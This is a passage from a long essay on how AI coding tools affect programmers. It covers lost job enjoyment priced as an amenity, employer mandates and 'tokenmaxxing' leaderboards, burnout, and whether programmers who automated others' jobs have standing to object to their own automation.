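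Microsoft encourages its staff to use AI tools, so its developers may be more accepting than most. But Mali and colleagues cite a survey of 481 programmers by Sergeyuk and others that found the same pattern. Respondents most enjoyed building new features and were least willing to hand that work to AI. They most wanted to hand over writing tests and documentation, which they enjoyed least. A team that wants to keep its programmers happy could give AI those tasks first, though it might work more slowly, since a capable agent can also save a lot of time on new features.

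### Putting a price on the loss

Enjoyable tasks are an amenity, a feature of a job that workers value apart from pay. We can therefore compare the value of the enjoyment a programmer loses with the value the tool adds. Suppose a tool adds $12,000 a year to the value of a programmer's work, and she values the enjoyment she loses at $5,000, meaning that a $5,000 raise would leave her as content as she was in the old job.

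| | She loses $5,000 of enjoyment | She loses $15,000 of enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's gain, without a raise | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Programmer's loss, without a raise | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Both together | $7,000 better off | $3,000 worse off |

In the first case, adopting the tool produces a net gain, and any raise between $5,000 and $12,000 leaves both her and her employer better off. Without a raise, she loses while her employer gains. In the second case, adoption produces a net loss. An employer who had to compensate her would not adopt the tool, because the $15,000 in compensation would exceed the $12,000 gain. An employer who didn't have to compensate her would still adopt it, and would record a gain in both cases.

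The $12,000 has to be left over after paying for the tool and the extra review. At the company that doubled its pull requests, Claude Code alone was costing about $10,000 a year per developer by April 2026.

Whether an employer has to compensate a programmer who enjoys writing code for having to use AI tools depends on whether she can leave. If another company will pay her the same and let her code by hand, her employer must raise her pay or let her do the same. That pressure weakens as more companies adopt the tools, and if they all do, she has nowhere better to go. So if nobody quits after an employer brings in the tools, it can't conclude that its programmers lost nothing.

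For someone like Capella Sánchez, the tool adds enjoyment as well as output, so a team average can mislead. Suppose that in a team of ten, seven people enjoy the work more with the tool, which is worth $3,000 a year to each of them, and three enjoy it less, a loss of $15,000 a year each. If everyone uses the tool, the team gains $120,000 in output and loses a net $24,000 in enjoyment, for a total gain of $96,000. If the three may go on coding by hand, the total is $105,000, because each of them would lose $15,000 in enjoyment to gain $12,000 in output. This assumes that their choice doesn't make the other seven worse off, which won't be true if the seven have to take on work the three no longer have time for.

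The enjoyment figure is the hardest to estimate. People asked to put a price on something they are about to lose have reason to name a high one, and they may do so sincerely because of the bias Rinaldi mentions. They may also adapt, as Orchard did over 18 to 24 months. But the loss can also grow. Mali and colleagues cite a study by Vella and Blincoe, who surveyed the same engineers twice, six months apart. The share who thought AI had worsened their focus, mental load or feedback on their work rose from 14% to 27%, though the average ratings for focus and mental load did not change significantly.

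The jobs programmers choose are better evidence of how much they value enjoyable work than the prices they say they put on it. A programmer who turned down a dull job at $100,000 for an enjoyable but otherwise identical one at $90,000 values the enjoyment at $10,000 or more. If a tool then makes her job as dull as the one she refused, she is earning $10,000 less than she could have earned for equally dull work.

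### Whether craft belongs in one's own time

The common reply is that employers pay for results, and that anyone who loves writing code can do it as a hobby in the evening, as Brennan does with knitting. People who feel the loss of coding accept much of this. Brennan says that the job is to fix customers' bugs in Linux, not to write code. Orchard thinks programmers have been lucky that "there's been a livelihood in craft up to now". Rašić (2026), in *"Code was never the hard part" is an insult to all programmers*, defends coding as a difficult craft that many programmers have built their identity on, but thinks that people who claim code is art and cannot be automated are avoiding the facts.

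The reply is right that liking a task doesn't oblige an employer to keep paying for it. But the programmer who chose $90,000 over $100,000 accepted enjoyable work in place of some of her salary, so losing that work is as real a loss to her as a pay cut. Her employer may be entitled to make the change, as employers are sometimes entitled to cut pay, but she may reasonably ask for something in return.

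Brennan also argues that writing code is part of what the employer pays for. Writing code to reproduce a bug teaches Brennan how the system behaves, which makes the next bug easier to fix. A manager can test this claim by checking whether people who write less of the code take longer to fix faults in it. A programmer who wants to persuade a manager may do better with this argument than by saying she enjoys coding, but only if it is true of her work. If the agent's fixes keep working and she still understands the system, her remaining objection is that she liked the old job better.

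The philosophers Gheaus and Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, reject the idea that people can do their satisfying work in their free time instead. They identify four things that people get from work besides pay: excellence (developing skills and accomplishing something with them), contributing to society, community with colleagues, and recognition. Excellence can't be bought and takes years of sustained effort. Most people spend much of their time at work, and those with children or other dependants have very little left over, so for most people a job is the only realistic place to achieve excellence.

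From this they argue that a labour market is unjust if it prevents people from getting these goods both at work and outside it, provided that society can afford an alternative. More controversially, they claim that as long as people have too little free time, justice requires that the chances to get these goods in paid work be distributed fairly. They accept that a basic income or much shorter working hours would weaken the case. Programmers could much more easily follow the advice to practise the craft in their own time if AI coding tools gave them a four-day week on the same pay.

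Economists since Adam Smith have answered this objection by arguing that pleasant jobs pay less and unpleasant ones more, so workers can choose the mix they like. Gheaus and Herzog reply that workers often can't choose. A job can change in mid-career, when someone has a family and a house and moving would cost too much. A programmer can be in this position when an employer changes the job from writing code to checking it.

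Yet they allow that the economists' picture may fit some groups, such as engineers choosing between large corporations and research institutes. They also expect their argument to matter most to people who lack qualifications, youth, good health or the ability to move. A well-paid programmer with several job offers is in a much better position, though her claim gets stronger if she can't move or if every employer within reach has made the same change.

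Their view also conflicts with the amenity calculation, since they hold that money can't make up for these goods. That is probably true for some programmers and not others. Someone who would gladly take the $5,000 has a complaint about pay. A programmer whom no realistic raise would satisfy should ask for changes to the job itself, such as keeping the design work or some of the difficult bugs.

Gheaus and Herzog's argument also applies to excellence in general, not to any particular way of achieving it. A programmer who now solves higher-level puzzles, as Orchard does, is still developing a skill. Malouf, who compares the job to that of a stenographer and a puppet, has a stronger claim to have lost one. Community may also suffer if people talk through fewer problems with their coworkers, as respondents to Mali and colleagues' survey reported.

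A later paper, *Good Work*, criticises Gheaus and Herzog for giving too little weight to doing good for others, which may be enough to make work valuable as long as it isn't otherwise bad. On that view, a programmer who enjoys her work less but fixes twice as many bugs for people who depend on the software may have better work than before, provided she cares about helping them.

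## When managers require the tools

A programmer who would rather write some code by hand, or who thinks the tools don't suit a particular job, can avoid them only if her employer lets her. Many employers now have mandates, which are instructions or targets for using AI coding tools. Some people who like the tools also object to mandates. *From Gains to Strains* (Feng, Afroz and Sarma, 2025) quotes a developer who thinks the tools are fine but says "what they've done to leadership expectations is absolutely awful".

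### From encouragement to dismissal

Encouragement is the mildest form of pressure, though it can feel like an order. Amazon said in October 2025 that it did not mandate AI use. But in Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), an Amazon engineer said that managers urged staff to use AI in every part of their work, even where there was no reason to. The engineer described the attitude as "You have to use it more and it has to make you more efficient."

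Pressure to use AI is stronger when a company states it as an expectation. In April 2025 Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told employees that embracing AI was "a baseline expectation", as Osmonbekov (2026) recalls in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*. Amazon later set a target of more than 80% of its developers using AI each week, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. A company-wide target leaves it unclear what will happen to a programmer who ignores it.

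Some employers consider AI use in performance reviews. Earlier this year Meta began requiring its engineers to use AI tools. Its performance system tracked hundreds of measures, including their AI-assisted coding and their use of tokens (the small pieces of text that an AI model reads or writes), according to 龙 in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Meta says it has always judged people by their contributions.

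Employers can set output targets without mentioning AI. One Meta executive asked a department for "5X productivity", and the company that doubled its pull requests had told its engineers to do so within a year. Programmers can then choose when to use the tools, but if nobody can reach the target by hand, the employer has in effect made the tools mandatory.

Michigan Public reports that an AI startup in San Francisco fired two engineers for not using an AI coding tool enough. Many more developers fear being fired. The consultancy Adaptavist surveyed 1,000 developers in five countries, and 37% worried that they could lose their jobs if they didn't use AI, according to *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026).

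The pressure people feel also depends on whether they believe the official policy. Amazon said usage figures would not affect performance evaluations, but several employees thought managers were watching them anyway, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Why an employer might insist

Employers often argue from competition. Simon Lau, an engineering manager at ChargeLab, which makes software for electric vehicle chargers, points out in LeadDev's *AI coding mandates are driving developers to the brink* (2025) that AI helps the company's competitors too. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has made the same argument to shareholders. According to TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*, Jassy credits Amazon's AI assistant with cutting the average time to upgrade an application from 50 developer days to a few hours. But Amazon sells that assistant, and upgrades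 are repetitive work that suits AI well. Competition is a good reason for a company to use AI wherever it helps, but that doesn't mean every programmer should use it on every task.

The time it takes to learn the tools is a better argument for a mandate. Suppose a programmer needs 40 hours to learn to use an agent well, and then saves two hours a week. After a 13-week quarter she is still 14 hours behind, but after 46 working weeks she is 52 hours ahead. If her manager judges her by the quarter, she has good reason never to start, even though she and her employer would both gain within the year.

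Some programmers do give up too soon. Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, interviewed 54 developers at a large software company in 27 pairs. Both members of a pair had the same manager, seniority and main programming language, but one used GitHub Copilot far more than the other. Over about two months in spring 2025, the typical frequent user had used it on 33 days and the typical infrequent user on five or six. The infrequent users more often dropped the tool when it failed, while their teammates tried another approach. One infrequent user planned to try again because managers had been recommending it more often. Another said that the team hadn't done much with the tools because its leaders hadn't really been pushing them.

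Sceptics may also be judging from old versions, since the tools have improved a lot since early 2025. This is a good reason to ask people to try the tools again every few months, but a weaker reason to make them keep using one they have just tested and found unhelpful.

Managers' impressions can be out of date as well, and many employers have no figures to correct them. In a LeadDev survey of nearly 600 people, only 31% of organisations measured the effect of their AI coding tools, up from 18% the year before (Kapani, 2026, *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?*). Only 26% of respondents had found a significant gain in productivity. Without measurements, an employer who requires the tools has no better evidence than a programmer who objects to them.

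Some of ChargeLab's engineers resisted AI tools at first. The company let them choose among several, and its technology chief learned to use the tools too. By April 2025 all 40 engineers used AI every day. They reported a productivity gain of about 40%, though people tend to overestimate such gains. ChargeLab also applied some pressure by setting a company-wide goal of saving $1 million in a year with AI, but it left people to work out where the savings were.

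### Raising expectations without giving time to learn

Many of the developers Miller and colleagues interviewed said that managers expected more of them because they had the tools. Tighter deadlines left them no time to learn to use the tools well, so they went back to the methods they knew. One said that after a few discouraging attempts the reaction was "let me just get this done and then I'll get to it". Another called it a "chicken or egg problem", because getting faster with the tool meant slowing down to learn it. Miller and colleagues call this the Productivity Pressure Paradox, in which pressure for quick gains keeps developers from learning the tools well enough to achieve them.

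The interviews are good evidence of how this happens, but not of how much output developers lose, because nobody measured their productivity. Deadlines are only part of the explanation, since in every pair one person had become a frequent user under the same manager. One of these frequent users set aside a whole day to learn the tool, while the other member of that pair tried only uses that colleagues had already tested. Since the interviews, agents that need less careful instructions may have shortened the time it takes to learn.

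Practical help was more useful than general encouragement. One developer was invited to more than ten meetings about AI in some weeks and didn't feel like attending any. Two members of another team praised a colleague who shared a screen and showed, step by step, how to use an agent for a job their team often did. Other developers had several days a term set aside for learning. Miller and colleagues suggest that companies hold "AI Fridays" or temporarily relax output targets.

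*The Fast and Spurious* (2025) also found that the belief that AI speeds up work can raise managers' expectations and put developers under more stress. One participant said that training and a clear policy had helped the team adopt the tools in a positive way.

### Burnout, anxiety and longer hours

Feng and colleagues surveyed 442 developers, whom they found mainly through open-source communities. Developers who reported more pressure to use AI and heavier workloads also reported more burnout. Someone one standard deviation above average on these demands tended to be 0.40 standard deviations above average on burnout, other things being equal. Developers with more control over their work and more help in learning AI reported less burnout, and someone one standard deviation above average on these resources tended to be 0.36 standard deviations below average on burnout.

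Workload accounted for most of the first link. Pressure to use AI made a smaller contribution of its own, which fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers measured burnout partly by asking whether people's workload was manageable, so some of the link with workload is built into the questions. They also surveyed everyone only once, so they can't tell whether pressure burns people out or exhausted people notice pressure more. The result is better evidence for giving programmers more say in how they work than for blaming mandates for burnout.

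One respondent complained of being "forced to use AI so a metric can be reported to the management". Adaptavist's survey, published in October 2026, suggests that many developers face similar pressure. It found that 52% use AI more often than they need to because their organisation expects it. In the same survey, 47% said that their employer judges them by their amount of AI use and not by how good their work is, and 58% said AI use is becoming a formal measure of performance.

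These are developers' own impressions, and developers can be wrong about what managers count. Adaptavist sells consulting to companies that are adopting such tools, so it gains if employers think they are handling the adoption badly. The sample or the questions may also have favoured critics. A third of respondents said they would rid the world of AI, whereas only 22% in Stack Overflow's much larger survey even had an unfavourable view of using AI tools. Someone who uses AI usefully all day and pointlessly once a week could also be among the 52%, so that figure doesn't show that half of developers use AI mainly to impress their managers.

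Forced use seems to explain only some of the worry about careers. Among developers who said AI was being forced on them, 61% felt more anxious about their long-term prospects because of AI, compared with 54% of the whole sample.

Some evidence also suggests that people work longer hours with AI, though it is less clear that mandates are the cause. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a University of California, Berkeley study of a US technology company that did not require its staff to use AI. After adopting it, employees took on more tasks and worked longer hours. They sent prompts during lunch and breaks, and some then found their breaks less refreshing. So people may work longer without being told to, and a higher target from a manager makes that more likely.

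The same article cites data from Multitudes, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Among more than 500 developers, merged pull requests rose by 27.2% and commits outside normal hours by 19.6%. Since out-of-hours commits grew by less than pull requests, the developers may have been saving more changes at all hours, with no larger share of them in the evening. However, Multitudes' chief executive says that in interviews, people described pressure to get more done and longer hours as a result.

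### Tokenmaxxing

In 2026 some programmers began inflating their AI use because it was being tracked. This became known as tokenmaxxing, a word that a March *New York Times* column brought to most people's attention, according to *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* (Pearl, 2026). Some executives treated heavy use as the mark of a good employee. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most of these tokens run on, said that "if your $500K engineer isn't burning $250K in tokens, something is wrong", according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026).

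Staff built some of the leaderboards themselves. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that an engineer at Meta made one that ranked colleagues by the tokens they used. Gergely also writes that developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce were burning tokens on purpose to do well on usage measures that they treated as targets. Amazon employees created a leaderboard called Kirorank, which scored people on their activity on the company's AI coding platform, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*.

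Fortune (2026) reported in May that Amazon staff were running an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the company's Kirorank leaderboard. Amazon shut the leaderboard down that month. Senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told employees that it had come from "good intentions", according to HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*.

Rising bills probably did a lot to end the fashion. A Bain consultant told the Associated Press (in a story carried by ABC News) that her clients' token costs were doubling almost every other month. At $200 a month for each developer, a company with 20,000 developers spends $4 million a month. Osmonbekov cites a report that one unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Anthropic's Claude in one month because it had not limited employees' use. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were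 capping their employees' AI use.

In April, Meta's technology chief warned against using AI tools just for the sake of it. In September, the company told engineers that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact", according to KIberblick's *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (2026). It removed "usage of AI" and the label "AI Native" from its review guidelines, which now say that people can achieve results with "AI or other means". Meta called this a clarification and said that it had never used such labels in reviews, but some employees disagreed.

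Meta still supported the tools and was encouraging staff to use a new agent of its own. AI agents were by then helping with 93% of its code changes. With adoption that high, counting who uses AI does little to show who is doing good work. Shopify's Lütke also complained in September about "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that colleagues then have to sort out.

Amazon's message to its engineers followed on 27 October. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), written by a senior Amazon engineer, calls measures such as token use and the number of code changes "deeply flawed" and "disconnected from what matters". Terkowitz writes that making them targets could raise costs and make the code more complex. When an engineer's work does not benefit from current AI tools, Terkowitz calls this "a finding, not a failing", and says the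 engineer should therefore write down why and tell colleagues and managers.

But Amazon kept the measures. Terkowitz says they still "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and suggests that managers find out why the lightest AI users on their teams hold back and whether the heaviest users produce correspondingly more. Terkowitz also says that anyone not yet using AI in their daily work should start as soon as possible.

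Neely (2026), a technology adviser, points out in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* that Amazon welcomes findings that the tools don't help but also watches the people most likely to report them. An engineer who notices both may decide it is safer to say nothing and use more tokens. Neely would judge such a policy by what happens to the first credible person who says the tool did not help. Amazon sells AI coding tools and presents its guidelines as a model for its customers, so its engineers can reasonably wait to see how managers act.

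### Why the token count stopped being informative

Suppose that before anyone tracks token use, one developer uses 50 million tokens a month and finishes 12 requested changes, while a colleague uses 10 million and finishes eight. Their manager correctly sees that the heavier user gets more done, and puts token use on a leaderboard. The colleague then sets an agent to summarise the same files every night, and the next month uses 90 million tokens but still finishes eight changes. The colleague now uses more tokens than the first developer but gets less done, and the company has paid for 80 million tokens of summaries.

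The figure was informative at first because people used tokens only when they needed them for work. Once the ranking gave them another reason to use tokens, the figure also depended on how much they cared about the ranking. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

A measure becomes unreliable faster when people can easily raise it without doing the work. One instruction to an agent is enough to raise a token count. Merged pull requests are harder to inflate because a reviewer has to approve each one, though people can split their work into smaller pieces. Completed requests from outside the team are even harder to inflate.

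Terkowitz's distinction between a measure and a target is sound, but a manager can't stop a number from becoming a target just by saying it isn't one. Amazon's staff inflated their token use after the company had said that usage would not affect evaluations. If people think a number might influence their pay or their chances of keeping their job, they will treat it as a target.

Even a genuine correlation between usage and output can mislead, because teams whose work suits AI will both use it more and gain more from it. Pushing up usage on a team whose work suits it badly may then raise costs without raising output. A review of the lightest users also needs care, because every team has a bottom tenth, even one in which everyone uses the tools all day.

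### Questions to ask about a mandate

1. What does the employer count? A count of the work that people finish and keep using is much better than a count of tokens or of code the tools wrote. In interviews for *Beyond the Commit* (2026), developers at the bank BNY Mellon wanted employers to consider whether AI lets people solve more problems by themselves, whether it makes work less frustrating, and how it affects code review as well as how quickly people finish tasks. In some countries the law or a union agreement also limits what an employer may count.
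2. Who does the extra review? If the target rewards only the authors of code, they gain by passing the checking to colleagues. A fair mandate gives reviewers time for it and counts that time in their appraisals, or requires authors to test and explain their changes first.
3. Is there time to learn? An employer who expects a programmer to spend 40 hours learning should take about 40 hours of other work off her for a while. If the deadlines stay the same or get tighter, she will probably fall back on what she knows or use the tool badly.
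4. Can a programmer refuse to use the tool on a particular task if she gives a reason? A good reason is specific, such as a record of three attempts that each took longer than writing the code by hand, or a rule against sending the customer's data to an AI company. She should be ready to try again when the tools improve. An employer who never accepts a reason won't find out where the tools fail.
5. Who answers for errors? A programmer who chooses to submit AI-written code without reading it is responsible for the result. If her employer requires so much output that nobody could read it all, the managers who set the target should share the blame. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code at Anthropic, told NPR in 2025 that an engineer should review every line of code. A manager who agrees with that has to set targets low enough to allow it.

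A manager might tell a team that AI must write half of its pull requests by the end of the quarter. Programmers can comply by giving agents unnecessary work, and the manager won't learn whether the tools help. Another manager might give each programmer two days away from other work to learn an agent, then ask her to try it on ten ordinary bug fixes and record how long she and her reviewer spend on each. This is also a mandate, but she can comply and still report that the agent made her slower.

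## Whether people who automate other people's work may object to the automation of their own

An employer can check a programmer's claim that an AI agent makes her slower. But a programmer who says that AI coding tools threaten her livelihood may hear only that programmers have been automating other people's work for decades. A manager who accepts this reply can dismiss almost any objection from a programmer without looking into it.

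### What Ptacek wrote

Thomas Ptacek, who has written commercial software since the mid-1990s, made the best-known recent version of this argument in *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* (June 2025). He points out that open-source software, which programmers give away, also eliminates jobs, since companies used to pay for databases. He calls programming "a field premised on automating other people's jobs away" and asks whether readers have talked lately to a travel agent, a floor broker, a record store clerk or a darkroom technician. He accepts that LLMs might displace many programmers, but writes that objecting on those grounds is "not a high horse we get to ride."

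People who repeat Ptacek's argument often go further than he does. He denies programmers the moral high ground, but he never says they have no right to object. He is unconvinced by investors who talk about new kinds of work, and he thinks things could get a lot worse for programmers. He also calls it bad strategy for executives to make people use the tools. Willison (2025) quotes Ptacek's later explanation that he wrote the essay more to shake up an uninformed debate than to persuade anyone.

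The stronger argument, written out in full, goes like this:

1. Programmers' work has removed other people's jobs.
2. Programmers took the pay for it and did not object.
3. Nobody may object to a rule that they have applied to others.
4. So programmers may not object when AI coding tools remove their own jobs.

### Whether programmers removed other people's jobs

Some software replaces people outright, and the programmers who write it know that. They know it, for example, when the software is sold on the promise that it will halve the customer's accounts department. But Ptacek gives examples without counting the jobs lost, and a count would have to subtract the jobs that software created, such as packing orders for online shops.

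Many people also share responsibility for each lost job. A travel agency closes because airlines sell tickets online, passengers like booking for themselves, and a manager decides to shut the branch. The programmers who wrote the booking site made this possible, but they didn't dismiss the staff. Other programmers have a much weaker connection to anyone's job loss. One might fix discount codes for an online shop that probably took customers from shops with more staff, while another who writes software for hospital scanners may not have replaced anyone.

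The claim that programmers have automated other people's work is roughly true of the field, but how true it is of individual programmers varies widely, and the people who object are individuals. A programmer hired two years ago bears no blame for what happened to record stores. To support the charge against her, a critic would have to name the software she wrote and the jobs it replaced.

The open-source example also helps the programmers' case more than Ptacek acknowledges. People who gave away databases reduced the paid work available to other programmers, and many were proud of it. A programmer who did that can hardly be accused of exempting her own trade from the competition she imposed on others, but she does need to explain why she welcomed free databases but objects to coding agents.

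### Earlier resistance by programmers

Programmers have objected to automation before, but mostly when it affected their own work. In the early 1950s they wrote programs as individual machine instructions. John Backus led the IBM team that created FORTRAN, a language in which people could write formulas for a program called a compiler to translate into machine instructions.

Backus (1976), in *Programming in America in the 1950s*, recalls that many programmers saw themselves as a priesthood guarding skills too complex for ordinary mortals. They welcomed simple aids that did clerical drudgery, much as one Microsoft developer in 2025 wanted AI to write the boilerplate and the tests. But they were hostile to more ambitious plans to open programming to other people, and derided them. They thought it foolish to believe a mechanical process could do the inventive work of writing an efficient program.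 Much of their work was scientific calculation, which rooms of people had once done by hand.

Programmers in the 1950s mostly resisted compilers by ignoring them. J. Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler had a compiler for formulas running at MIT by January 1954, but Backus could find only three early references to it in print. He blames the priesthood of programmers, though they also had a practical reason to ignore it, because its programs ran about ten times slower than handwritten ones when computers were very expensive to run. His own team finished the first design of FORTRAN by November 1954 and gave talks about it to prospective customers. With a few exceptions, the customers responded with indifference and scorn until the compiler was nearly finished. After three years' work, the FORTRAN compiler produced programs that could match handwritten ones and often ran faster.

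Backus is a party to this dispute, and he admits that his impressions are biased. For years he mistakenly told people that a demonstration of the MIT compiler had inspired FORTRAN, until he saw a letter he had written in May 1954, which showed that the project was already under way before the demonstration. He may also have misjudged what his rivals thought. But a 1954 article by J. H. Brown and John W. Carr III supports him on one point. It reported that many professional users of the machines strongly opposed letting people enter ordinary decimal numbers, because they didn't want to turn the work over to "the uninitiated".

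In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus writes that programmers before 1954 "rightly" regarded their work as a complex, creative art, so he agreed with them about its value. But the compiler proved them wrong about whether a machine could do it, regardless of whether they were selfish or had ever put anyone else out of work.

In the 1970s the dispute was about employers. The sociologist Philip Kraft wrote about programmers as workers in *Pushing Professionalism (or Programming the Programmer)* (1974), then interviewed programmers and their managers for *Programmers and Managers* (1977). He argued that managers were deliberately "de-skilling" programming, breaking the work into simpler parts so that they could employ fewer skilled people and pay less. He saw this purpose behind several new methods, including structured programming, which builds programs out of a few simple, standard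 patterns.

Kraft said openly that he had become a partisan of the programmers. Edsger Dijkstra, who criticized the book in *A book review*, also had a stake in the answer, as a computer scientist who had done much to promote structured programming. He added "(sic!)" when he quoted Kraft's claim that nothing in the logic of computing had forced these changes. Later historians give Kraft some support. Ensmenger and Aspray argue that high-level languages and structured programming reflect companies' worries about the supply, training and management of programmers, and *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over* describes a long conflict between programmers' craft and their managers' "scientific" methods. Even Backus says that FORTRAN began with an economic problem, because writing and debugging programs cost more than running them.

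The claim that programmers never objected to automation is therefore false, but the charge that they object selectively is harder to answer. *AI, computers, and looms*, an essay by a front-end web developer called Thudfactor, discusses a viral post whose author wanted a robot to clean the bathroom, not to make art or help with coding. Thudfactor, whose grandfather was a school janitor, points out that some people clean bathrooms for a living.

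### A hypocrite can be right

Suppose a programmer who wrote payroll software says that companies shouldn't replace people with machines and give them nothing in return. Her past work doesn't affect whether the claim is true, since a nurse who had never automated anyone's job could make the same claim.

Philosophers separate the truth of a criticism from the critic's standing to make a complaint that others ought to answer. In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), G. A. Cohen says that a person who is criticized can deny the act, justify or excuse it, or challenge the critic's right to condemn them. In one of his examples, Shapiro complains that Goldstein missed an evening at their club, and Goldstein replies that Shapiro missed two the week before. Shapiro's criticism may be sound, but his own absences leave him badly placed to make it.

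Cohen adds that critics can also lose standing by sharing responsibility for the act they condemn. A superior can't condemn a subordinate for obeying his order, even if the subordinate should have refused, though everyone else still can. This is a problem for managers who use the argument against programmers. An executive who ordered payroll software and then dismissed the payroll clerks has little standing to criticize the programmer for writing it, while the clerks have much more.

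Philosophers disagree about why hypocrites lose the standing to blame others. R. Jay Wallace argues that blaming someone commits you to examining your own conduct (quoted at length in Todd, 2019, *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*). A hypocrite doesn't do this, so she treats her own interest in escaping blame as more important than the other person's, as if they were not moral equals. Wallace objects to people condemning something they once did themselves only if they haven't come to terms with their past.

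The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several other positions. Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller hold that a hypocrite forfeits the right to blame others for breaking the rule in question. Ori Herstein holds that a person blamed by a hypocrite may ignore the hypocrite's demand without weighing its merits. Others hold that even hypocrites have standing to blame, or doubt that it is wise to dismiss their objections. Herstein's view is the most useful to a manager who wants to ignore a programmer, but it covers only her demand. If laying people off without compensation is wrong, the manager had a reason not to do it before she objected, and ignoring her does not remove that reason.

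These philosophers are mainly discussing blame, and a programmer can object without blaming anyone. She can tell her manager that she will struggle to pay her mortgage, ask for six months' notice, or warn that nobody else understands the billing system. That warning may be useful to her manager even if she has automated travel agents' work.

Even wrongdoers may keep some grounds for complaint. Saul Smilansky has argued that this is paradoxical, because people who have wronged others seem to have no right to complain when they receive the same treatment, yet some treatment seems wrong whoever receives it. Shaham (2011), in *Is There a Paradox of Moral Complaint?*, argues that the conflict can be resolved, for instance where the wrongdoers have already faced a sanction. Few people would count writing payroll software as a serious wrong, so programmers have an easier case to make than wrongdoers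 do.

The charge of hypocrisy is hard to sustain once we ask whether replacing the clerks was wrong. If it was acceptable, the programmer did nothing wrong by helping and has nothing to be hypocritical about. In that case she is mistaken if she now says that replacing workers is unacceptable, and whoever answers her should explain why. If replacing the clerks was wrong, she has something to answer for, but replacing her is wrong too. Someone defending the tools will want to say that replacing the clerks was acceptable, and then has to argue about automation rather than the programmer.

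Todd makes a related point about young people who tell their parents, "you went to parties where there was alcohol when you were young". They usually mean that drinking at parties isn't really wrong and that their parents once knew it, not that it is wrong but their parents have no right to say so. Telling a programmer "You automated other people's jobs" may likewise remind her that she used to think automation was fine. That is a reasonable challenge, and she should be able to say what is different now or why she changed her mind.

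### An argument that would silence almost everyone

Nearly everyone gains from automation. The clerks who lost their jobs to payroll software wore machine-woven clothes and may well have booked their holidays online. If gaining from automation were enough to take away people's right to object to it, the clerks would have had no right to object either.

The usual reply is that programmers did more than benefit from automation, because they earned their living by it. But so do the engineers who design factory robots, the salespeople who sell them, the consultants who advise on which departments to cut, and the accountants who install payroll software. Managers fit the description better than most programmers do, since they choose which jobs to remove, yet few people think that a factory manager dismissed without notice has no right to complain.

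Someone might also say that the clerks would have taken the programmer's job if they had had the skills, so they are no better than she is. Todd argues that "you would have done the same" can mean two things. It can be an attack on the critic, which is fair if we know that the critic doesn't care about the people harmed. It can also mean that anyone in the same position would have done it, which casts doubt on whether the person criticized deserves much blame. Almost anyone with the skill would take a well-paid job writing office software, and that is a reason to go easy on the programmers who did.

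Ptacek doesn't apply the argument to everyone. He thinks AI is probably threatening visual artists unfairly, says he can't talk to the artists in his family about it, and doesn't blame them for how they feel. He could defend the difference by saying that artists never made a business of automating other people's work. But the unfairness would still have to come from something AI does to artists, and AI might be doing the same thing to programmers.

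### Getting standing back

Wallace's view leaves room for a programmer to recover her standing by examining her own record. Todd goes further and argues that standing depends only on whether the critic is now committed to the values that the act violates. For him, being committed to a value means at least accepting it as genuine and having some motivation to act on it. In one of his cases, Paul leaves his wife and newborn child at 25 to travel the world. By 45 he has reconciled with them and is a devoted husband and father. Todd thinks Paul may condemn another 25-year-old who does the same thing, as long as Paul doesn't pretend to find it incomprehensible.

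Todd also imagines three shopkeepers who are furious at a shoplifter. The first steals from other shops. The second has tried to, but his car broke down every time. The third would like to but has no way of getting to the shops. Todd argues that none of them has standing to be outraged, because all three care equally little about other people's property and differ only in luck. If he is right, a programmer's standing to complain about automation doesn't depend on how many jobs her software removed. Someone who wrote only games and never thought about displaced clerks has no better standing than someone who wrote payroll software, and may have worse standing if the payroll programmer has since thought hard about what she did.

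A programmer who starts caring about displaced workers just as her own job comes under threat will still look suspicious. Todd accepts that a critic may reform before people trust her judgement. He compares her to a film critic who once raved about a terrible film, and whose reputation doesn't recover as soon as she admits the mistake.

She can make her conversion more believable by backing the same protection for other people, especially when she loses something by it. Suppose her company plans to cut both its customer support staff and its programmers, with a fixed sum for severance pay. If she argues that programmers should get most of it because their work is more skilled, the support staff have good reason to ignore her. If she argues that everyone should get the same number of months' pay, she accepts a smaller payment, which is much better evidence of her conversion than a post about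 solidarity.

### The author of the payroll software

Suppose a programmer writes payroll software for her employer, which then dismisses twenty payroll clerks. Ten years later, the company plans to replace her with a coding agent. She could object that she should not lose her job, or that nobody should lose a job to a machine without compensation.

If she says only that she should not lose her job, people will ask why. She might answer that no one should lose a job to a machine, but she helped break that rule twenty times. She might say that programming is more creative than payroll work. That could affect how much she enjoys the job, but a clerk without wages finds it just as hard to pay rent. Or she might say that the agent will make expensive mistakes. This is the best of the three answers because it is a claim about the tool that the company can test on past work without considering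 the clerks. If she offers no rule, she is telling people about a loss, and they can sympathise and try to help, as they should have done for the clerks.

The objection that nobody should lose a job without compensation is different, because it covers the clerks too. It would not have stopped her from writing the software. Suppose the software cost $150,000 to write and compensation is six months' pay.

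| | Twenty clerks | The programmer |
|---|---|---|
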